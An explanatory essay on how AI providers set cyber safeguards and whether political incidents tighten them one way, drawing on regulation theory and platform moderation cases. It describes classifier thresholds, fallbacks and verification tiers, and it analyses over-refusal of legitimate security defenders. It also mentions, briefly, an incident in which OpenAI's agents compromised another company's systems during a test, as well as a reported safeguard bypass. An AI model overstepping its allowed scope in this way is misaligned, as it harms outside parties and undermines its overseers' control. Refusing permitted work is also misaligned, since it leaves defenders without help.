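# AI safeguards after political incidents: one-way tightening and the cost of refusals to security defenders

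## What are AI cyber safeguards, and what would count as a ratchet?

AI cyber safeguards are measures that companies running large language models use to try to keep those models from helping with attacks on computer systems. They grew more important in 2026, as general-purpose models became good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, both publish fairly detailed accounts of their safeguards, and outsiders know how the safeguards work mostly from those accounts.

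When a safeguard acts, the user gets a refusal, which here means any response that withholds the help asked for, whether a flat block, an evasive answer or a switch to a weaker model. Refusals stop both criminals and defenders. Defenders are people with authority to protect a system, such as incident responders, malware analysts, software maintainers and the penetration testers whom a company hires to break into its own network. A safeguard ratchet would be a pattern in which political incidents tighten the safeguards and nothing of comparable force loosens them afterwards. An incident is political if it brings public or government pressure on a provider, whether or not it did much harm.

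### One question, two senders

Suppose a hospital's staff delete an unknown program from a machine, but it returns after a restart. An incident responder asks an AI model how this kind of malware survives a reboot, so that she knows which start-up script or scheduled task to remove and what trace to look for on the other machines. Someone writing malware could ask the same question and want the same answer. Security people call malware's ability to survive a reboot persistence, and they call this sort of knowledge dual use because it serves both attack and defence. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a plainer example, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a patch or a break-in.

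The responder's reboot question could fall into either of two categories in Anthropic's post on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the model it released in June 2026, depending on how one reads the question. The post lists persistence as a high-risk dual use, which Anthropic means to block, and malware reverse engineering as a benign use, which it means to allow. OpenAI drew a similar line for vetted defenders who used its GPT-5.5 model. They got fewer refusals for malware analysis, but persistence stayed blocked.

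Safeguards that sort senders by their stated purpose are easy to fool, as Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) show in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They gave three leading models two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files that look like passwords, download them, then wipe the logs. The requests differed only in their preamble, yet all three models refused one and carried out the other. Anyone can write a false preamble, so a safeguard that relies on it favours people who lie convincingly.

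Linder and colleagues propose judging the technical content instead. They rate each request on how much of an attack it would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much skill it takes, how much it helps defence, and how often legitimate users ask for it. One of their examples compares two questions about making software run automatically, one when a user logs into Windows and the other when a Cisco Meraki network device boots. Three standard attack taxonomies put both questions in the same class, but their raters gave the Windows question a lower risk and a lower skill level, and judged it far more common in legitimate work. Content can therefore help separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, but it isn't enough by itself, because two people may send the same Windows question for different purposes and, as Linder and colleagues concede, an attacker can split a job into pieces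 that each look harmless.

### The layers that can refuse

Providers layer several imperfect safeguards, an approach engineers call defence in depth. The innermost layer is training the model itself to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model with two boundaries. The standard one permits a good deal of dual-use work. A stricter one, which OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers risky, rules out most of it, so the same request can get different answers on different accounts.

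Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests to the main model or its answers, and can block them. At OpenAI, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches a sensitive field such as cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model classifies the answer using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in one of the worst categories. For some uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and pauses the output while a second check runs.

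Instead of blocking a flagged request, a provider can use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic does this when it passes flagged requests from Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI once did something similar with users who looked suspicious, but it reports in its GPT-5.4 documentation that it dropped the practice for cybersecurity and began blocking individual messages instead. With GPT-5.6, according to an OpenAI help page, users can choose to wait for an additional safety check or retry with a faster, weaker model. A fallback is less restrictive than a block, but it still withholds help from a defender whose task needs the stronger model.

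After a run of flagged requests, OpenAI may also apply the additional checks to everything an account sends, including requests that have nothing to do with security. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that an entire business using the models through the company's API may temporarily lose access if it does not label its individual users. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field. It probably affects malware analysts more than most users, because their job involves sending suspicious-looking requests all day.

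The outermost layer controls who can use which model, and with which safeguards. Verified access programmes give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. These programmes have become complicated. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI offered two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, kept its standard safeguards for everyone outside the Red tier, and individuals could not apply for that tier.

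Refusal counts depend on which of these layers were running. OpenAI runs many of its published safety tests on the model alone, without the classifiers, so a test can show the model answering a question that would be blocked for a paying customer.

### Two errors and one threshold

A classifier makes a false positive error when it blocks a harmless request and a false negative error when it lets a harmful one through. In the simplest design, it gives each request a score *s* for how dangerous it looks and blocks the request if *s* reaches a threshold *t*. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests with *s* ≥ *t*, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful requests with *s* < *t*. Lowering *t* can raise the false positive rate but never reduce it, and can reduce the false negative rate but never raise it.

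In a hypothetical set of 10,000 security requests, 100 are harmful. At one threshold, the classifier catches 80 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the other 9,900, or 198. At a lower threshold, it catches 95 and wrongly blocks 8%, or 792. The lower threshold stops 15 more harmful requests but blocks 594 more legitimate ones. Even at the first threshold, most of the blocked requests are legitimate, which happens with quite accurate classifiers when attackers are rare.

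Providers knowingly choose the lower threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The trade-off also appears in measurements, though the clearest pair of figures comes from biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two OpenAI models with their safeguards on, and OpenAI published the results. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused and allowed 99% of the benign ones. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. Misses therefore fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while false positives rose from 1% to 4.7%. That looks like the effect of a stricter threshold, but the model and its training also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate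 the threshold's effect.

But the tradeoff between missing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones is fixed only for a given classifier. A better classifier separates the scores of the two kinds of request more clearly, so both errors can fall together. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both, handling harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refusing fewer harmless ones, though this was on the company's own general safety tests, which cover far more than security. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Either a better classifier or a higher threshold could cause such a drop, and distinguishing them would require the miss rates before and after the update.

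Overall block rates are also misleading. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions disrupted, not a measure of false positives. The figure is also an average across all users, so a team that does only security work could get refusals in far more than 5% of its sessions without changing the average much.

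### Mistakes and policies

A provider may refuse legitimate users by mistake or by design. A false refusal withholds help that the provider's policy meant to allow. For example, Anthropic counts it as a mistake when Fable 5 declines to help someone debug ordinary code. A policy block is a refusal that the provider intends, knowing that some of the people refused are legitimate, such as when Fable 5 declines to write an exploit for a hired penetration tester. Anthropic acknowledges that such work is routine for security professionals, but expects to block it until it can better confine it to "known good actors".

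Requests caught in the safety margin fall between the two. Anthropic expects and accepts these blocks, but says it would prefer to allow many of the uses they affect. Blocks on those uses are best counted as false refusals, because a more accurate classifier would remove them without a change in policy.

A policy block, by contrast, would remain even if the classifier made no mistakes. Removing it takes a different policy or proof of who is asking. OpenAI's figures for Astra show how much difference that proof can make. When asked to build proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is really dangerous, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks under standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue switched on, although its skill was the same in both runs.

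Providers offer separate remedies for policy blocks and mistaken blocks. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lets professionals apply for verification, which lifts blocks on high-risk dual use but not on prohibited uses such as ransomware development. Users can report and appeal mistaken blocks through a form. The distinction is less clear in practice. Anthropic listed malware reverse engineering as benign for Fable 5, so a block on it counted as a mistake. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that classifiers on its generally available models might interrupt malware analysis and advised affected professionals to apply for verification, which is the remedy for a policy block, even if the refusal was a mistake.

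### Three claims and a rival explanation

The ratchet thesis bundles together three claims, and any of them can fail while the others stand.

1. Political incidents cause providers to tighten their safeguards.
2. Providers do not later undo the tightening.
3. The cost of the tightening falls hardest on defenders.

The first claim fails if safeguards would have tightened on the same schedule anyway. The second fails if providers later allow the requests they had begun to block, though this depends on what counts as undoing a block. Anthropic's biology update restored answers to ordinary users, while a verification programme restores them only to those who apply and pass. Evidence that many defenders are refused does not prove the third claim, because other users are affected too. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks might interrupt work with no obvious link to security.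 Proving the third claim requires a comparison between groups that includes refusal cost, meaning what a legitimate user loses in time, quality, money, privacy or security.

The main alternative to the first claim is that safeguards tighten because models become more capable, and considerable evidence supports it. OpenAI grades its models for dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, and the grade triggers the safeguards. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to rate "High" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deployed its most comprehensive cyber safeguards to date as a precaution, although the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks. OpenAI says it has strengthened those safeguards with every launch since. Anthropic also set Fable 5's classifiers conservatively at launch, before any government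 had intervened.

The two causes, incidents and growing capabilities, often occur together. In 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems while running a cybersecurity test, an event known as the Hugging Face incident after the AI platform involved. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) mentions the incident in its headline and growing cyber capabilities in the summary beneath it. OpenAI attributed Astra's safeguards to both the model's new "Critical" rating and lessons from the incident. We can't tell from statements like these how much each cause contributed.

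Timing can help show whether capability or incidents drive tightening. If capability is the driver, tightening should cluster at the launch of stronger models, and providers with equally strong models should tighten at about the same time, whether or not they have had an incident. If incidents are the driver, a provider should tighten an existing model soon after an incident, while competitors that had no incident do not. The best single test is a model that stays the same while its safeguards change. Fable 5 comes close to this. Anthropic added a stricter classifier between the model's suspension in June 2026 and its return, although its own testing found that weaker models could do what the reported bypass had got Fable 5 to do. New capability does not explain that change. Pressure may explain it, but so may the discovery of the bypass, since a company that learns of a hole in its safeguards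 has an ordinary engineering reason to close it. Separating these two explanations requires asking whether the response was in proportion to what the incident revealed.

The two explanations also differ on what should happen later. If safeguards track capability, a block should end once the blocked ability is no longer unusual. Anthropic applies this idea in its draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. It is less clear whether providers relax their safeguards on the same principle. In March 2026 OpenAI concluded from a randomised trial with laboratory novices that GPT-5, which it had treated as High-risk in biology, had not reached that level. It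 then rated the comparable GPT-5.4 mini below High as well, but still gave it the full biological safety training.

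## Why might a provider tighten after an incident and not loosen later?

A provider that keeps a safeguard after the reason for it has weakened may simply be cautious, as OpenAI may have been with GPT-5.4 mini. The ratchet thesis holds only if there is some further reason why tightening is easier than loosening. Research on governments and drug regulators suggests several, though not all of them apply to AI companies.

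### Higgs's ratchet effect

The economic historian Robert Higgs developed the best-known theory of this kind to explain the growth of the US government, first in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (1985) and then in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He divides a crisis into five stages. Government grows at its normal rate, expands suddenly when a war or depression begins, stays large while the emergency lasts, shrinks when it passes, and then resumes normal growth. The ratchet appears in the fourth stage, when government shrinks, often by a lot, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. This gap lasts indefinitely. If it closed, Higgs would count the episode as temporary.

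The relevant comparison is therefore with the path government would have taken without the crisis, not with its size just before it. The same applies to AI safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider refuses 5% of benign security requests before an incident, 15% just after it and 9% a year later. If growing capabilities would have raised the rate to 9% anyway, the incident had no lasting effect. If they would have raised it only to 6%, the incident caused the other three points, and these are a ratchet even though the provider has reversed more than half of the increase.

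Higgs explains the sudden expansion partly by the way governments hide costs. A government that needs soldiers can use taxes to pay enough to attract volunteers, or it can draft people and put much of the cost on them. He argues that governments in an emergency prefer controls like the draft because citizens are slower to notice the cost of those controls than a tax bill.

Higgs accepts that new agencies acquire staff and clients who resist cuts, but he thinks beliefs do more to explain why government retreats only partly after a crisis. He argues that people who live under emergency controls find that the disasters they feared don't happen. Officials get better at running the controls, while nobody learns much about managing without them. In an essay for Econlib, an economics website, he gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

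### How well the theory fits the data

Tests on US spending give the theory shaky support, because its best example changes with the statistical method. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined federal budgets since 1800 and at first saw ratchets at the Civil War, the Great Depression and both world wars. Once he allowed for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's budget to resemble the last, he could clearly identify only those of the First World War and the Depression. Both occurred near a major change in the underlying growth rate, so he doubted that crises had caused them. Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori, in *Wars, Redistribution, and Civilian Federal Expenditures in the US*, found ratchets around the Second World War, including in transfers and veterans' spending, but none around the First.

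Sweden is another difficulty for Higgs's argument. In a 2014 Econlib debate, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that it built a large government without fighting in either world war. One reply was that both wars affected Sweden anyway, and that its spending fell only partway back after 1945. But according to Higgs's own Econlib essay, Swedish government spending rose from 31% of GDP in 1960 to 60% in 1980, so much of the growth came in peacetime.

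Higgs replies in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that such critics measure the wrong thing. His theory also concerns the scope and power of government and the beliefs of the people who run it, which budgets capture poorly. This makes the theory harder to refute, but researchers can at least measure regulation, which resembles AI safeguards more closely than spending does. *War and the growth of government* (O'Reilly and Powell, 2015) studied all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found, roughly as Higgs would predict, that they permanently widened regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government.

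Other kinds of crisis fit this pattern less well. *Crises and Government* (Young and Bologna, 2016) covered 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 and found mostly insignificant effects, except that inflation and currency crises tended to reduce regulation over the following ten years. *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2019) covered 69 countries and found some evidence that crisis policies outlast the governments that adopt them. Governments could reverse these policies, but on average a change of ruling ideology did not clearly lead them to do so.

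This evidence suggests that policy ratchets exist but are far from automatic, and that the kind of crisis matters. Young and Bologna's result could mean that voters blamed the existing controls for the inflation. If so, a provider might loosen its safeguards after an incident in which an AI's refusal caused the damage, for example by leaving a hospital's defenders without help during an attack.

### Who gets the blame

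Higgs's theory is mainly about what a whole society comes to accept, while the political scientist Kent Weaver looks at the incentives of the person making the decision. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), he argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore sometimes give up discretion even when using it could win them credit. A company does something similar when it blocks a whole category of requests, since no employee then has to vouch for any particular one.

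However, *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. It is unclear whether customers and governments would be as forgiving of an AI company.

Drug regulators are blamed far more for approving a harmful drug than for rejecting or delaying a good one. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the sedative thalidomide caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, and the US Congress responded in 1962 with a stricter drug law. Vogel (1989), in *AIDS and the politics of drug lag*, writes that the law made approval slower and more expensive. Numerous studies concluded that it harmed Americans by denying them drugs available elsewhere, but its critics had almost no political influence until the AIDS epidemic.

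The usual explanation is that a harmful drug approval produces visible victims, while patients who die waiting for a drug seldom know that it would have saved them. *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims* (Williams, 2018) quotes Alexander Schmidt, who complained in 1974, as head of the agency, that he could not find a single congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* makes the same argument but acknowledges that the agency's defenders dispute how much harm the delays do. Both come from free-market advocates who generally dislike regulation.

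In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015), the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser reach a similar conclusion with an explicit model. They give each death that a drug causes a weight *w*, relative to each death that it prevents. A regulator with *w* = 1.5 would barely accept a drug that saves 15% of patients and kills 10%, because 10 × 1.5 = 15. They favour *w* = 1, with which a regulator would approve any drug that saves more people than it kills. They argue that the FDA gives far more weight to the deaths it could be blamed for.

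### A worked example

The same kind of weight can describe an AI provider's choice of threshold. In this invented example, a provider receives 1,000,000 security requests, 10,000 malicious and 990,000 benign, and can choose between two settings of its safety classifier.

| Setting | Malicious requests caught | Malicious requests missed | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 (90%) | 1,000 | 49,500 (5%) |
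| B | 9,700 (97%) | 300 | 148,500 (15%) |

Moving from A to B stops 700 more malicious requests but refuses 99,000 more benign ones. If a miss is as bad as *w* false refusals, the move is worthwhile only when 700*w* is greater than 99,000, which means *w* must be above about 141. A provider that thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false refusal should choose A, and one that thinks it is 200 times as bad should choose B.

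An incident can give a provider good reason to raise *w* by showing that a miss does more harm than it had believed. It can also show that attackers are more common than the provider had believed. If 20,000 of the million requests were malicious, B would catch 1,400 more of them but make 98,000 more false refusals, and the break-even weight would fall to 70. A provider with a weight of 100 should then tighten, even if its estimate of the harm of a miss hasn't changed.

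But an incident can also raise the provider's weight without changing the harm. Suppose a miss does $10,000 of damage on average and a false refusal costs the user $100. Society's weight is then 100, and A is the better setting. The provider bears only part of each cost. Before the incident, it expects to lose $1,000 from each miss, through reputation and legal trouble, and $10 in lost business from each false refusal, so its weight is also 100.

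After the incident, journalists and officials are watching, and the provider's expected loss from a miss rises to $3,000. This raises its weight to 300, so it moves to B. The provider avoids $2.1 million in expected losses and gives up $990,000 in business. For everyone together, the move prevents $7 million of damage and costs users $9.9 million. The provider still gains because users bear most of the cost of refusals, just as draftees bear much of the burden of the draft in Higgs's account.

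Providers can also refuse too little. Attackers' victims are usually outsiders too, and a provider that ignores them will set its safeguards too loosely. If a miss in the example did $20,000 of damage, society's weight would be 200, the original setting would have been too lax, and public pressure would have pushed the provider in the right direction. Tightening after an incident is therefore not by itself evidence of overreaction.

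### What could keep safeguards tight

If a provider stays at B because it now believes, perhaps correctly, that misses are worse than it had thought, this is not a ratchet, because the provider would go back if the evidence reversed. In the example, the weight might fall from 300 to 100 once the journalists and officials lose interest. The provider would then return to A if nothing prevented it.

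A ratchet requires a penalty for loosening. Suppose that, for the provider, this penalty is equivalent to 49,000 false refusals per million requests. Returning from B to A would save 99,000 false refusals and allow 700 more misses, so it would be worthwhile only if 99,000 − 700*w* were greater than 49,000, which means a weight below about 71. At weights between 71 and 141, the setting therefore depends on the provider's history. For example, a provider whose weight has fallen back to 100 after an incident stays at B, while a competitor with the same model and weight but no past incident stays at A.

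To prevent loosening, the penalty has to recur or be very large. At a weight of 100, returning to A is equivalent to avoiding 29,000 false refusals per million requests. A single bad headline equivalent to 49,000 false refusals would only delay a patient provider, because the benefit of loosening would offset it after about 1.7 million requests.

One penalty that could recur is blame for whoever last loosened the safeguards. At setting A, the provider misses 1,000 malicious requests, 300 of which it would also have missed at the tighter setting B. If it returns from B to A, outsiders can't tell those 300 from the 700 that got through because of the change, so critics can blame the decision to loosen for every successful attack. A manager who leaves the safeguards at B doesn't face that accusation, because the misses at B look like the attackers' doing and refused users have no single decision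 to point to.

A promise can make loosening even harder. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, gives the example of politicians who pledge never to support a tax increase and so can't later accept one without looking like liars or hypocrites. A company may find a promise to a government harder still to break, because the government can retaliate. If Anthropic made officials such a promise when it brought back Fable 5, removing the new classifier would mean breaking it as well as accepting more misses.

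Weaver also describes a way around the problem by agreeing in advance on a trigger that makes the unpopular change automatically. Politicians like such triggers because an automatic change leaves them with "clean hands". An AI provider could likewise announce an expiry date when it adds a safeguard. But whoever sets a trigger can usually cancel it. Weaver notes that Swedish and German politicians softened automatic pension cuts as elections approached.

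A third barrier to loosening is that nobody counts some of the harms caused by refusals. A provider can easily count the requests it blocks, but not the breaches that continued because a defender got no help. Tight safeguards also limit what the provider can learn, since it never sees what users would have done with the answers it withheld. In a related argument about drugs, Viscusi and Zeckhauser say that when two drugs carry the same expected risk, a regulator that can revise its decision should prefer the one whose risk is less certain, because the regulator will learn more from experience with it. A provider could gain some of this knowledge if it chose to review samples of blocked requests or briefly loosen its safeguards for a small group.

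Frequent incidents can produce what looks like a ratchet even without any of these barriers. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) describes an extension of Higgs's model to "compounded" crises, using US nuclear weapons as the example. Nazi Germany prompted the programme, and a nuclear-armed Soviet Union later gave the government a reason to expand it. The paper also offers an explanation for why nuclear arsenals began to shrink in the mid-1960s, so even this expansion partly reversed. If a new AI incident occurred every few months, a provider's weight might never fall far enough to show whether the provider would loosen.

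### What pushes the other way

Even the FDA eventually approved drugs faster. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the median approval time fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003 for standard drugs, and from 14 months to about 6 for priority drugs. Part of the pressure came from patients. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, AIDS was a rare case in which the people waiting for drugs were so organised and vocal that officials faced consequences for withholding approval. *New Rules for New Drugs* describes how the epidemic reversed older attitudes to risk, as patients became willing to try any drug with the slightest chance of working.

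AI users can complain more easily than most patients. A defender who gets a refusal usually knows it at once and can report it or take the work to another provider, which a patient waiting for the FDA can't easily do. The drug comparison is therefore a weaker argument that AI safeguards will tighten and not loosen later. The comparison is stronger for evasive answers, which users may not recognise as refusals, and for people who suffer indirectly, such as the hospital's patients.

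Money also helped speed up the FDA. A 1992 law set target times for the agency's reviews and let it charge drug companies fees, which added to its resources. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that the faster review tracks did not formally change the criteria for safety and effectiveness, though some critics worried that haste would compromise safety.

A better classifier could similarly let an AI provider refuse fewer benign requests without missing more attacks. Suppose one in the invented example caught 97% of malicious requests, as B does, but refused only 5% of benign ones, as A does. The provider could then answer 99,000 more benign requests than it does with B, and nobody would have to defend a decision to accept more risk. But the provider would have to pay for the improvement, and it has less reason to do so if the refusals do it little harm.

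Competition can make refusals more expensive for the provider. In the example, if users switched companies more readily, so that each false refusal cost the provider $25 of business instead of $10, the provider's weight after the incident would be 120 instead of 300, and it would stay at A. Some evidence from government suggests that competition weakens ratchets. *Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances* examined 1,034 Texas school districts and found that budgets responded more to overspending than to underspending. This ratchet was stronger in districts with less competition and less voter influence.

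However, competition helps defenders only if some provider stays looser. Weaver lists "jumping on the bandwagon" among the ways politicians avoid blame, and AI companies could do the same by all tightening after one company's incident. Defenders would then have few looser providers to switch to.

A provider has another reason to loosen once other models can do the same work, because a refusal then mostly sends an attacker to one of them. This is especially true when the alternatives include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. If nine in ten blocked attackers could get equally good help from another model, refusals would prevent only a tenth as much harm, and a weight of 200 based on harm alone would fall to 20. That is low enough to justify a return to A even with the penalty for loosening. But a provider's weight also depends on blame,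 and journalists and officials may blame the company whose model an attacker used, even if the attacker could have used any of a dozen others.

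## What happened when online platforms tightened their rules after scandals?

Years before AI companies did, video sites, social networks and code-hosting services had to decide under public pressure how strict their rules should be. Five well-known cases from 2017 to 2025 show what they chose and whether they later changed those decisions. The cases can't show how often platforms loosen their rules again, because quiet corrections rarely become well known.

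### YouTube and the Syrian war videos

In early 2017 major advertisers boycotted YouTube because their advertisements had run alongside terrorist propaganda (Tubefilter, 2017). Governments were also pressing platforms to act against extremists. That June Google, which owns YouTube, promised to train new classifiers to find extremist videos. In *Four steps we’re taking today to fight terrorism online*, Google acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that footage of an attack may be news when the BBC broadcasts it but glorification when somebody else uploads it.

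YouTube's *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online*, from August 2017, reports that within weeks the new software had more than doubled the number of videos the company removed for violent extremism. Over 75% of the previous month's removals came before any person had flagged the video. YouTube also said that the software was more accurate than people in many cases.

But the software also removed films of the Syrian war made by activists and local journalists, often in places that foreign reporters couldn't reach. Investigators rely on such footage. According to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*, the International Criminal Court issued warrants for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based largely on seven videos of killings posted on social media.

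Early counts of the Syrian channels YouTube shut down disagree. In The New Arab's *Assad's crimes may be forgotten*, Syrian Archive co-founder Hadi al-Khatib said YouTube had shut some 180 channels since June 2017. The Archive, which saves copies of war footage, worked from a review of about 900 groups and individuals. Benton Institute's *Erasing History* reports that some 900 channels were shut within a few days, but that figure may actually be the number of groups and individuals the Archive reviewed.

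Later counts are more careful, because the archive could compare its own copies with what was still on YouTube. In 2019 Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, writing for the archive and two other campaigning groups, reported that at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations had become unavailable, including 381 that showed airstrikes on hospitals or other medical facilities. Human Rights Watch reports that by June 2020, 361,061 (21%) of the 1,748,358 YouTube videos in the archive's collection were gone.

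These figures overstate what YouTube removed, since some uploaders delete their own videos or make them private. About 12% of the tweets in the same archive had also disappeared. That gives a rough idea of how much material disappears without YouTube's classifiers, although Twitter was removing extremist accounts too.

YouTube restored many videos. By the autumn of 2017 al-Khatib's group had recovered about 20 channels with some 400,000 videos. In March 2021 TRT World reported that the archive had helped restore more than 650,000, which was more than it had counted as missing the previous June. Yet almost a quarter of the archive's collection was still unavailable, according to Rudaw. YouTube was correcting individual mistakes but keeping the system that made them. In March 2020 it temporarily let the software remove some videos without human review during the pandemic.

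Restoration also required someone to argue for it. Al Jaloud and colleagues point out that restoring content is nearly impossible when the uploader is dead, under arrest or without email, all of which are common in war.

Human Rights Watch accepts that there is a good case for removing extremist videos quickly. Its account of Myanmar shows what can happen when a platform removes too little. In 2017 the security forces used Facebook to spread material that dehumanised the Rohingya minority and incited violence, during a campaign that drove more than 740,000 people into Bangladesh. Facebook later admitted that it had failed to prevent this. One expert blamed a shortage of moderators who could read Burmese and software that couldn't process a common Burmese font. YouTube's classifiers may also have prevented attacks, though nobody can say how many.

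Human Rights Watch therefore asks platforms to keep what they remove and make it available to investigators. US companies already do something similar with images of child sexual abuse, which they must take off their sites but preserve for 90 days. Keeping removed posts would save much of the evidence that investigators now lose, without leaving propaganda online.

### FOSTA and the market for commercial sex

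Backpage, a classified-advertising site, dominated the online market for commercial sex in the United States, and members of Congress accused it of enabling sex trafficking. Senator John McCain, who co-sponsored legislation against the site, called its legal protection "disgraceful", according to The New Republic. In response, Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which took effect on 11 April 2018.

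FOSTA made it a federal crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote prostitution. Operators face up to 25 years in prison if they promote the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregard that their conduct contributes to sex trafficking. The law also narrowed platforms' immunity for what their users post.

Federal authorities had seized Backpage five days earlier, using older laws. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could not separate the effects of the two events. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) reports that the two together led many operators to close or suspend their US platforms or move them overseas. Buyers and sellers scattered across other sites, including dating services and boards where customers review sex workers.

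Much the same had happened in 2010, when 17 state attorneys general pressured Craigslist, then the leading site. Craigslist closed its "adult" section, and the trade moved to Backpage.

Prosecutors hardly used FOSTA. By March 2021 they had charged the aggravated offence once, against the owner of the website CityXGuide, and had not sought compensation for victims in that case. They had also charged the basic offence in a 2019 case, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count. One person had sued for damages under the law, and the court dismissed the suit. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was still new and that racketeering and money-laundering charges had worked well against such platforms.

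The law may have had an effect even though prosecutors seldom used it, because GAO found that operators moved abroad to escape prosecution. Supporters were also right that traffickers used the internet heavily. Defendants found buyers mainly through the internet in 390 of the 466 federal sex-trafficking cases active in 2019 for which the method is known (84%). But evidence that closing sites reduced trafficking is lacking.

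The evidence that Backpage's closure hurt police investigations is stronger. A 2019 FBI document acknowledged that the bureau had become significantly less able to identify and locate victims and traffickers after the site closed. Investigators knew the site well, and it generally answered their legal requests for information. Overseas platforms may not answer at all, and a formal request through a foreign government can take months or years.

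Advocates for sex workers say FOSTA also hurt the people they represent. In Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate by new GAO report* (2021), they treat GAO's findings as confirmation of their warnings, although GAO studied enforcement and did not measure the safety of sex workers. FOSTA was still in force when GAO reported, three years after Congress passed it.

### YouTube and the hacking lessons

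A smaller dispute at YouTube more closely resembles the one over AI cyber safeguards because it affected people who taught computer security. The site's rules on dangerous content came to ban "instructional hacking and phishing", which included showing viewers how to bypass secure systems or steal passwords. Packt's *YouTube's ban on instructional hacking and phishing videos receives backlash* traces the written rule to a copy of the page that an internet archive saved on 5 April 2019. YouTube said the rule wasn't new, and moderators had removed hacking videos before under other rules. No particular scandal seems to have prompted the rule, so the case is poor evidence that incidents cause tightening.

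In July 2019 Kody Kinzie, who made a series called Cyber Weapons Lab, couldn't upload a video about launching fireworks over Wi-Fi because YouTube had given his channel a strike, a penalty that blocks uploads. He told followers the strike was for an earlier video about a known weakness in Wi-Fi equipment, according to a post quoted in bit-tech's *YouTube strikes infosec channels for 'instructional hacking' content*. After the story reached the press, YouTube said it had flagged the channel by mistake, and it reinstated the videos, DV Hardware reports.

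YouTube kept the rule, which is reasonable for a video that teaches viewers to steal their neighbours' passwords. But many lessons on how attacks work are useful to both attackers and defenders. MalwareTech's *YouTube's Policy on Hacking Tutorials is Problematic* (2019), on the blog of the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, argues that people can't stop hackers if they don't know what hackers do. There are no good figures for how many such lessons YouTube removed, or how many teachers stopped making them.

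### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Hutchins took the other side in a dispute two years later. In early March 2021 Microsoft patched four flaws in its Exchange email server software that attackers were already using. Dark Reading reported that at least ten advanced hacking groups were exploiting them and that attacks had risen rapidly since the patch. On 10 March Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher, posted a proof-of-concept exploit that combined two of the flaws on GitHub, a code-hosting service that Microsoft owns. Vice's *Researcher publishes code to exploit Microsoft Exchange vulnerabilities on GitHub* reported that GitHub removed it within hours.

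GitHub said that the code broke its policy against active exploits. Many researchers suspected that Microsoft was protecting its own product. Hutchins doubted this and defended the removal in Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*. He said that publishing a complete working attack was reckless while more than 50,000 servers still lacked the patch. Jang told CyberScoop that publication would push organisations to install the patch.

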